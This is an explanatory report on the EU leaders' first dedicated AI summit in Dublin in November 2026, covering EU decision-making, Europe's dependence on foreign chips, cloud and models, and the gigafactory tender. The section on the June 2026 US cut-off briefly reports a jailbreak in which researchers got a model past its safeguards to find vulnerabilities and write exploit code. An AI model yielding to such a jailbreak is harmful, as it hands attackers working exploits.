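# The EU leaders' artificial intelligence summit in Dublin, November 2026

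## What was the Dublin meeting, and what could it decide?

The Dublin summit was an informal meeting of the leaders of the European Union's 27 member countries, and their first devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). It was held at the Convention Centre Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa chaired it as president of the European Council, the body in which the national leaders set the EU's political direction. Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister), hosted it. Ursula von der Leyen also took part as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

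Two guests, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, joined them. Mensch is chief executive of Mistral, a French company that develops AI models. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He has warned publicly about AI's dangers since 2023.

By the end of the day, the leaders had called for more investment and closer cooperation on AI, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. They also discussed the war in Ukraine, a late addition to the programme. They passed no law and committed no money because a meeting of this kind has no power to do so.

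The leaders were in Dublin for two consecutive summits. The European Political Community, a looser forum, met in the same building on 12 November. The Irish Presidency's *Meeting of the European Political Community (EPC)* describes it as a place for informal political and strategic discussion across the continent. About 50 leaders attended that meeting, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. Britain and Ukraine belong to the forum but not to the European Council, so Friday's discussion of AI was limited to the 27 EU member states.

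### Who does what in the EU

The European Council consists of the 27 national leaders, its own president and the president of the Commission. Only the national leaders can vote, and they rarely do because the body normally works by consensus. This makes it slow and lets a single determined government hold up the rest. The EU treaties task the European Council with setting the Union's general political direction and expressly deny it any part in passing laws.

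Costa calls the leaders together, sets their agenda and looks for a position they can all accept. He runs no government and has no vote. The full-time post dates from the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, and Herman Van Rompuy of Belgium was the first to hold it. In a speech in Brussels at the start of December 2026, Costa listed the three main responsibilities of EU leaders as security and enlargement, economic strength, and steering technological change, according to a summary in The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026).

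The European Commission drafts nearly all EU legislation, proposes the budget and enforces some of the rules. Its proposals need approval from others. When von der Leyen gave a figure for the investment Europe needs, she had the power to propose EU spending but not to approve it.

A third institution, confusingly named the Council of the European Union or just "the Council", is where national ministers meet. It passes EU laws together with the directly elected European Parliament. Its presidency rotates among the member countries every six months, and Ireland held it in the second half of 2026. Martin and Costa were due to discuss the coming presidency in Dublin in December 2025, according to the Government of Ireland's *Taoiseach to meet European Council President António Costa in Dublin* (2025). During the presidency, Irish ministers chaired most of the ministers' meetings and drafted compromises,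 including the working text of the EU's long-term budget. The role gave them no authority over the leaders, whose meetings Costa chairs.

Roughly speaking, Martin's department ran the Dublin event and Costa ran the discussion. The country holding the presidency often hosts an informal summit during its term, as Cyprus did in April 2026, just before Ireland took over.

### Why the leaders could steer but not bind

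A formal European Council meeting usually ends with "conclusions", a text that all 27 leaders have accepted. Conclusions are political instructions that ask the Commission to propose something or ministers to act faster. A court would not enforce them, but officials take them seriously because every government has agreed to them. An informal meeting normally adopts no conclusions. The Irish Presidency's official notice of the Dublin event, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, gives its purpose as open political discussion and strategic reflection. For the April meeting in Cyprus, *Carta de invitación del presidente del Consejo Europeo António Costa* (Costa, 2026) promised "political guidance" on the long-term budget, which is about as much as an informal meeting can produce.

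Informal meetings of EU leaders have occasionally produced joint declarations, though these have no legal force. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the leaders met informally at Versailles and issued one on defence and energy.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, shows how long it can take to get from a leaders' request to a binding rule. In October 2020 the European Council asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Parliament and the ministers then negotiated the text and approved it in the spring of 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages afterwards. More than three and a half years passed between the request and the law, and nobody had to do anything differently during that time.

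The EU decides its spending differently. Its long-term budget is a seven-year spending plan, and the one now under negotiation covers 2028 to 2034. All 27 governments must agree to it, and the Parliament must consent. In practice, the leaders negotiate the main deal at a formal European Council, usually after several failed attempts. A sum proposed at an informal summit is therefore only at the start of this process. National leaders can also promise money from their own treasuries, but their parliaments then have to vote for it.

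Costa justifies such a meeting by pointing to an earlier one. In February 2025 he gathered the leaders for an informal retreat on defence. A year later he invited them to another, on competitiveness. He wrote that the first had given European defence "a strong boost" and that he wanted the same political impulse for the economy (Costa, 2026, *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*).

Costa is hardly a neutral judge of his own meetings, but the sequence of events gives him some support. The retreat took place on 3 February 2025. In *Invitation letter by President António Costa*, he then called a special European Council for 6 March to take "first decisions". There the leaders took up the Commission's plan for up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. The Commission published the legal proposal on 19 March, and ministers adopted it as law on 27 May, less than four months after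 the retreat.

AI policy is unlikely to move that fast. In early 2025 European governments feared that the United States would stop protecting them, and they used a treaty clause for exceptional circumstances that let ministers adopt the loans without a vote in the Parliament. The same fear would have pushed the leaders towards the loans anyway, so the sequence does not prove that the retreat led to them. The example does suggest that an informal meeting can matter when a formal one follows soon, with a proposal ready for it. The next European Council after Dublin was due on 26 and 27 November, and Costa said that the EU would return to AI in February 2027.

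### Costa's invitation

Costa had been planning the discussion since at least the summer. In July 2026 RANE's *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026), a risk-analysis firm's notice based on Politico reporting, said that it would take place at one of the year's three remaining summits and that preparations had begun but no agenda was settled. In June the US government had cut off foreign access to the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) linked this to European worries about dependence on the United States. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* took the plan as a sign that European governments now saw AI as a matter of national security and geopolitical influence as well as regulation.

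Costa (2026) sent the leaders the formal invitation, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, on 3 November, ten days before the meeting. He argued that AI was developing so quickly that the leaders themselves now needed to discuss both its opportunities and how it was transforming economies and societies (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). In a post on X that evening, he named three aims: to strengthen the EU's competitiveness in AI, to strengthen its "AI sovereignty", and to contribute to international cooperation on governing the technology.

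Competitiveness here means both whether European companies can build AI that sells and whether the rest of the economy uses AI well enough to keep up with American and Chinese rivals. AI sovereignty is part of what EU officials call technological sovereignty, the ability to develop, run and use key technology without depending on suppliers or governments outside Europe. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) cited a steering note for the meeting that listed the foreign suppliers Europe depends on for technology ranging from chips to the most advanced models. The third aim, governance, concerns rules and safeguards that no country can set alone.

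Costa presented the first two aims as a pair. They may well coincide in the long run, but they can conflict in the short run. Hürriyet Daily News described Mistral as Europe's leading model developer but said its technology lags behind that of its American and Chinese competitors. A European manufacturer that chooses Mistral's model over a leading American or Chinese one gains some independence but may give up some performance. Much of the argument over European AI policy is about who should accept that trade-off, and for how long.

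Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, described two planned conversations about AI. The leaders were to discuss Europe's position in the global AI landscape with Mensch, and AI safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider effects on society with Hinton. The topics for Hinton go well beyond the international cooperation mentioned in Costa's post, but they fit the letter. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026), a Slovak news report, listed the letter's topics as competitiveness, technological sovereignty, safety and the consequences of AI's rapid development.

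The leaders' only outside guest on industry was the head of a company that stands to gain if European governments favour European suppliers. The guest on risk was one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI. The announced list included no American or Chinese developer, and no one from the companies, hospitals or public offices that would have to use the technology.

### Was it really the first?

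Press reports differed on what was "first" about the meeting. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) called it the leaders' first AI discussion. Stanciuc called it their first summit devoted to AI, and Xinhua their first in-depth discussion. Costa made a narrower claim, calling it a first *dedicated* discussion at leaders' level.

The Euronews version overstates the case, because the European Council had been issuing instructions about AI for nine years. In its October 2017 conclusions, it asked the Commission for a European approach to AI by early 2018, and in June 2018 it asked for a coordinated plan with the member countries. The October 2020 request about high-risk systems also came from a formal meeting. The conclusions of that meeting called for more public and private investment in AI, and investment was still the leading theme in Dublin.

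AI had also come up in the leaders' dealings with the rest of the world. The European Council's *Timeline international summits addressing artificial intelligence* includes Costa's speech on AI to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and an EU summit with Egypt the following month. The closest precedent for the Dublin meeting is probably the Tallinn Digital Summit of September 2017, where Estonia, which then held the presidency, hosted the EU's leaders for a day on digital policy. AI was one of many subjects covered, along with cybersecurity and taxing internet companies.

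The earlier cases therefore support Costa's version. The leaders were invited to Dublin to discuss AI, which had previously been a few paragraphs in a longer text or one item on a crowded agenda. They did not give it the whole day, though. By the time they met, the European Council's official page for the event, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government*, also listed support for Ukraine.

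### The other AI summit in Dublin

A search for "the Dublin AI summit" will also turn up a different event, the International AI Summit, which the Irish presidency scheduled for 14 October 2026 at the Royal Dublin Society (RDS), a conference venue on the other side of the Liffey. The Irish Presidency's *International AI Summit* describes the event as the opening of European AI Innovation Month, a series that was to close in Brussels on 17 November. The leaders' meeting fell during Innovation Month.

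The October event was a conference on how AI could "revolutionise" European competitiveness. Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions* described a planned audience of chief executives, investors, academics, officials and heads of government, with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, among the speakers. Martin also used the occasion for domestic business. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026) reported that week that he was setting up a committee of Irish ministers on AI, which he would chair. This was an Irish government decision and had no bearing on what the 27 leaders would discuss a month later.

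## How much does Europe depend on foreign AI technology?

European companies supply only a small part of what it takes to build and run AI. American companies design most of the chips and run most of the cloud services, and the most capable models come from the United States and China. Europe is strongest in making the machines that chip factories use.

The steering note for the Dublin summit, a short paper that leaders receive beforehand to frame the discussion, listed computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as inputs that come from providers outside Europe, according to EconoTimes. It linked stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy. A second EconoTimes report, *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026), added that European investors had yet to match some of the large, risky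 investments in AI, which are often funded from outside the EU. A company that starts in Europe can therefore end up with mostly foreign owners.

Costa said Europe could become "a leading and sovereign player in key areas" of the AI value chain, which runs from chip-making machines to finished applications. He did not propose that Europe make everything itself, and the phrase does not specify which areas he meant.

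### Chips and the machines that make them

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips but owns no chip factories, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures its leading products. Europe's own chipmakers, such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics, sell mainly to carmakers and industry. The American company Intel runs the EU's most advanced chip factory, at Leixlip, just outside Dublin.

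In a 2025 review, the European Court of Auditors put the EU's 2022 share of the world chip market at just under 10%. It cited a Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030, well short of the official target of 20%. Those figures cover all chips, and Europe's share of AI chips is certainly much smaller.

Europe is much stronger in the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC could not produce Nvidia's best chips without them. *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, names two more European strengths: ASM, another Dutch company, in equipment that deposits very thin layers of material, and Zeiss of Germany in advanced optics. Zeiss supplies the mirrors for ASML's machines.

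### Data centres and cloud services

Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, estimated in June 2026 that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the US and 15% for China, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). A policy brief by CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, so by either estimate its share of computing power is less than a third of its share of output.

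Europe appears more dependent on foreign technology when data centres are counted by owner rather than by location. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large data centres in Ireland, which add to the computing power located in Europe. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad, so a data centre's location only partly determines who controls it.

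Most businesses rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying chips. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and that all the European providers together had about 15%. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2% each. The European share had fallen from 29% in 2017 because European providers grew much more slowly than American ones. According to *Europe's Path to Competitiveness in the Global AI Race*, a 2024 collection from the German think tank cep, companies that develop AI increasingly rent from the same few American firms.

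### Models and software

Roughly a third of the world's most-cited AI papers originate in Europe, according to the EESC's *AI and EU global competitiveness* (2025), a presentation on the EU advisory committee's website. But few of the resulting ideas become leading models. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The EESC presentation lists Hugging Face, the main online library of downloadable models, among France's key AI companies, though the company, whose founders are French, has its headquarters in New York.

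Money explains some of the gap. Between 2020 and 2024, AI investment came to $300 billion in the United States, $62 billion in Europe and $58 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reproduced by McKinsey. China produced far more leading models than Europe for about the same sum, which suggests that money isn't the only factor. However, the comparison probably leaves out much Chinese state support, and a single country can concentrate its spending in a way that the EU's 27 members cannot.

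Europe has some successful software companies, above all SAP, whose programs run the accounts and supply chains of many large firms, but it imports far more software than it makes. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. These include the office programs in which many employees first use an AI assistant, and Nvidia's programming tools, which make it hard for developers to switch to another company's chips.

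These layers depend on one another, so a European product can still depend heavily on foreign technology. Lovable, a Swedish company and one of Europe's best-known AI start-ups, relies on American models for its service, which turns a plain-language request into a working app.

### Where Mistral stands

Mistral still trailed its American and Chinese competitors in November 2026, but the AFP news agency's report in Hürriyet Daily News included no measure of the gap.

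In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model that anyone can download and run. By the company's account, it entered sixth among downloadable models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. The best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, ranked higher still. This is a rough measure, and the exact position is out of date because all the leading developers have released new models since. But AFP's description suggests Mistral has not caught up.

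A company that wants to summarise documents or answer routine customer questions may never notice the difference between the best AI models and others. The difference matters much more for long programming tasks or for finding weaknesses in software, where the best models can do things that others cannot. A European government that switched to Mistral would no longer need an American model developer, but it would still depend on American chips, because Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 chips from Nvidia.

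### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

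Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to end access to both for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department used export controls, which Washington usually directs at rivals such as China and Russia, but the order made no exception for allies.

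The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. But some early reports, including *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026), said that only users outside the United States had lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere.

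The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. The concern turned out to be a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

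Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the order had taken its best product off the market. But its comparison with other models was specific enough for competitors to check, and the government later let Fable 5 return after a fairly narrow fix.

That fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing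 the model’s return*. European governments, whose citizens had also lost access, took no part in the settlement and received none of these commitments.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations, but kept the limits on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and users worldwide could return the next day. Europeans were cut off for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days until the controls ended. Press accounts often say two weeks, which fits the partial clearance for Americans.

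The new caution in Washington affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European customer who had reacted to the June order by moving to another American supplier could have run into the same problem.

### How European governments reacted

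The immediate damage in Europe was probably small. The models had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on them, and older models still worked. European politicians were alarmed mainly because the order showed how quickly such a thing could happen.

The Commission's first response was mild. Bertuzzi reported that its spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also treated the episode as further evidence that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called for cooperation on the most advanced systems and described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

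Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, responded more harshly. It "strongly" condemned the decision and demanded faster investment in research and computing capacity, according to *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026). The group had already asked for a debate on technological sovereignty, which was due the following day. Politicians who agree on little else also called for European AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal alongside Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties in France and the Netherlands.

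At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europeans would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", as DW reported. The same day, he led talks there with other leaders and technology executives on how to get those models to Europe through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled because France wanted an alternative in the long run but had no equivalent to use in the meantime.

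The EU already had a policy of reducing dependence before the order, which gave heads of government an easily explained example of the problem. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty. It contained proposals for two laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and a strategy for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. EUbusiness' *EU pushes for leadership in artificial intelligence, cloud computing* (2026) described the package as a response to heavy dependence on outside suppliers.

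### The argument that dependence is dangerous

In its simplest form, the argument is that a supplier's government can stop the supply, even if it isn't hostile. In June the United States acted out of concern about cyberattacks, and allied users lost access because nobody in Washington had a strong reason to spare them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from an advisory body published three days after the US order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

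A government also gains an advantage from being able to cut off a service that another country's hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, even if it never does so. It can use that advantage in any dispute with that country, whether over tariffs or fines on technology companies. Dependence is therefore a problem for regulation as well as supply, because the EU may hesitate to enforce its rules against companies it cannot do without.

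On the day of the Dublin summit, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, compared AI with Europe's past overdependence on outside suppliers of fossil fuels and critical minerals. "We should not make the same mistake," he told AFP, as eNCA's *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026) reported, and he wanted investment in new technologies. Estonia had recent experience of such dependence, having left the Russian-controlled electricity grid only in February 2025. Many of the other leaders had spent 2022 looking for replacements for Russian gas, and in 2025 European carmakers ran short of parts when China restricted rare earth exports.

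The comparison works better for some layers of AI than for others. A country that loses its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has, as a factory can keep using its stock of minerals for a while. Models that run on a foreign company's servers are more like gas in a country without storage tanks, because the service ends as soon as the supplier cuts it off. A downloaded model is safer than either, since no government can take it back. Cloud services and closed models are therefore the most urgent risk, even though Europe's shortage of chips may take longer to fix.

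The risk extends beyond AI. In October 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX slowed Ukrainian drones that relied on its Starlink satellite network, leaving civilians more exposed to Russian attack, according to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, connects the case with the sovereignty debate and notes that Europe's planned replacement for Starlink is not expected before 2029. Because a company controlled the service, good relations with Washington might not have prevented the slowdown.

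### The case for secure access instead

Most people agree that dependence carries risks, but they disagree over how much of the technology Europe has to make itself to reduce them. Full self-sufficiency would mean matching Nvidia, TSMC, the American cloud companies and the leading model developers, although Europe has so far invested only a fraction of what they have. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* calls self-sufficiency "economically infeasible and strategically confused" and argues that sovereignty consists of leverage and choice, not ownership. The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells cloud services in Europe. That is a reason to read the institute's advice with some care, but it doesn't affect the point about cost.

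The papers in cep's 2024 collection include a similar warning from a source without that connection. They advise against costly subsidy races in advanced chips and data centres, and prefer targeted spending on research, fair competition and skilled workers. Governments could pay heavily to build a second-best version of something that others already sell, and European companies could then become less competitive by using it.

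If the United States needs something from Europe as badly as Europe needs American models, each side has a reason to keep supplying the other. ASML is the obvious source of such leverage, and Europe's large consumer market is another. James Green, a researcher at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, told AFP that the EU should strengthen its leverage "to ensure access to the best models" and also improve the business case for developing AI in Europe, eNCA reported.

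ASML is harder to use as a bargaining tool than it looks. Its most advanced machines contain an American light source, which gives Washington influence over where they are sold, and since 2019 the Dutch government has kept them out of China under American pressure. Withholding machines would hurt ASML and its Taiwanese customer before it hurt anyone in Washington. It would also work slowly, because a factory that cannot buy a new machine loses output months or years later, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access in an evening.

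The June episode also gives Europe reason to doubt that being a trusted partner would protect its access. According to DW, Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption from the order. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so it is hard to see what the EU could have offered at short notice to win an exemption. A written agreement negotiated in advance might work better. However, access returned within three weeks, and Europe managed without a model of its own in the meantime.

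Some proposals fall between self-sufficiency and trust in Washington. *AI preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. It also proposes a jointly governed European institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with enough computing power to train advanced models. Sharing the cost would make the project more realistic, but the partners would still have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia.

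Downloadable models are probably the cheapest protection against a repeat of what happened in June. *Back to the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank that is not part of the EU, proposes reserving a substantial part of the EU's planned public computing capacity for training open-source models and hosting them free of charge. It cites an estimate that businesses would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source programs did not exist. That estimate covers ordinary software, and models cost far more to train than most programs cost to write. Still, a ministry or hospital could keep a downloadable model on its own servers as a fallback, even if it normally used a better American one.

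## What happened to the EU's earlier plans for AI data centres?

The EU's main plan for increasing its own computing power was to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running the most advanced AI models. Von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. When the leaders met in Dublin 21 months later, companies could bid to build seven of these centres, but the EU had not chosen a site or signed a contract for any of them. It had made more progress with a network of smaller centres called AI factories.

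### What an AI gigafactory is

The tender is for four medium gigafactories with at least 75,000 chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), gives the minimum as 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips for every site, but that figure applies only to the three large ones.

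EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, runs the programme. It counts chips by their performance relative to the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for possible bidders. A newer chip can do the work of several H100s, so a site could meet the minimum with far fewer actual chips. The slides date from June 2026, before the call opened, and EuroHPC marked them as preliminary.

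An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, which is the average use of more than 300,000 European homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site that opens in 2028 should need less electricity for the same computing power. The Commission estimated that each gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

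A centre of this size would be new for the EU's public programmes but not for the industry. Elon Musk's company xAI switched on 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis in 2024 and said it had built the site in about four months. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires three to four times as many top chips as the most powerful AI factories have. Some press reports made the comparison with the largest data centres of any kind in the EU, which goes further than the official text.

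### How the financing is meant to work

Companies would build and run the gigafactories. The EU and national governments would take part mainly as customers, buying computing time for researchers, public bodies and businesses. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) uses the term "anchor customer" for this role. A company with a guaranteed buyer should find it easier to raise the rest of the money.

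The June slides set out the process:

1. Companies and investors form a consortium and bid. The lead member must be established in the EU and under EU control. Together the bidders need an average turnover above €200 million a year.
2. Outside experts help to score each bid on its technical quality, its likely benefit to European AI and its finances. The final ranking also depends on the number of chips and the price of computing time.
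3. EuroHPC signs a contract with each winner on behalf of the EU and the governments taking part.
4. The winner has up to 18 months to install a first phase of at least 25,000 chips at a medium site or 40,000 at a large one.
5. EuroHPC checks the installation and starts buying computing time, for which the company can send a bill every quarter.
6. The winner then has up to 12 months to expand the site to its full size. Further public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

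Bidders must also have built and run an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. The minimum is set at a small fraction of what a gigafactory would use, presumably because few European companies have run anything much bigger.

The EU and national governments can together fund up to a third of the investment in computing equipment, each paying half of that share. The amounts per site in the slides, multiplied by the number of sites, match the €10 billion of public money that the Commission announced in July.

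| Source of money | First phase | Expansion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget | €1 billion, secured | €4 billion, subject to the next long-term budget | €5 billion |
| National governments | €1 billion, to match the EU | €4 billion, to match the EU | €5 billion |
| Private investors | No split given | No split given | €20 billion or more |

Only the €1 billion in the first row was certain when the call opened, as Stan (2026) said at the time in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The secured EU money comes to €100 million or €200 million per site, between 2% and 5% of the estimated cost.

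This arrangement protects taxpayers, who pay nothing for a data centre that never opens. But the companies must raise very large sums before they receive any public payment. They must also quote a price for both phases, although nobody can yet promise public money for the second. An indexation clause allows some adjustment of the later prices.

### From €20 billion to €30 billion

Von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion for AI, at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. A group of investors had earmarked €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years, and she proposed to add €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories. In April 2025 the Commission raised the number to "up to five" and asked companies whether they were interested.

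The Commission received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 possible sites in 16 member countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. These were non-binding, but Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* gives the strong response as the reason the Commission increased the plan to seven sites.

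The Commission first aimed to open the formal call by the end of 2025. But EuroHPC needed a wider legal mandate before it could support gigafactories, and the regulation that gave it one came into force only on 20 January 2026. In June EuroHPC told possible bidders to expect the call in early July. It opened on 30 July, with €10 billion in public money and an expected €20 billion or more from private investors.

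In 2025, €20 billion was the size of the proposed gigafactory fund, but in 2026 it was the private share of a €30 billion plan. In the Czech news report *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák concludes that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion of public money. That reading is plausible, but the Commission said in 2025 that it would "mobilise" the money, a word that EU announcements often use for public and private funds together.

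The planned total rose from €20 billion to €30 billion mostly because the number of sites rose from five to seven. The average per site rose only from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion.

InvestAI's €200 billion goal is much wider than the gigafactory funding, but some accounts merge the two. One, by a group of bidders, described InvestAI as a plan to raise €30 billion. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) distinguishes them. It also lists a proposed €20 billion InvestAI facility that still needed formal approval in November 2026, so the fund announced in Paris did not yet exist in its promised form.

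In Dublin, von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The July call had already included both figures. The gigafactories had no locations yet, although EuroHPC expected them to be in at least seven countries. Von der Leyen also estimated that day that Europe needs at least €500 billion, but this covered far more than gigafactories.

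### What existed by November 2026

The call was originally due to close on 12 November, the day before the summit, which would have let von der Leyen tell the leaders how many bids had arrived. EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that it had done so after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days and three weeks remained before the original deadline.

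On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the four medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the three large ones. It also told bidders that, for technical reasons, they would have to resubmit anything they had already entered in the system. In total, the deadline had moved back twelve weeks for the medium sites and three weeks for the large ones.

The Commission had wanted the gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If the evaluation takes as long as EuroHPC planned in June, the winning bidders for the medium sites would sign contracts around April 2027 and could take until about October 2028 to open them. Only the first phase would be ready by then. Expanding to 75,000 or 100,000 chips could take another year, so most of the promised computing power would probably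 not be available before 2029.

Some companies had made detailed plans. Three days after the summit, Nokia and four partners said they would bid for a gigafactory spread across Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they had yet to choose (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The June rules allow such a network but require at least one site to reach full size. The Czech telecoms company České Radiokomunikace was already building a large data centre near Prague, which it hoped to expand into a gigafactory. Sedlák reported that the Czech state had promised to invest too.

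The smaller AI factories were much further along. These centres combine public supercomputers with free help for start-ups and other small companies. EuroHPC had 19 of them under way in 16 countries, costing €2.6 billion, as well as 13 "antennas", which extend the service to other regions. EuroHPC also had supercomputers across Europe, including JUPITER in Germany. These machines are useful for research and for training smaller models, but a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, would need far more chips than any of them could offer.

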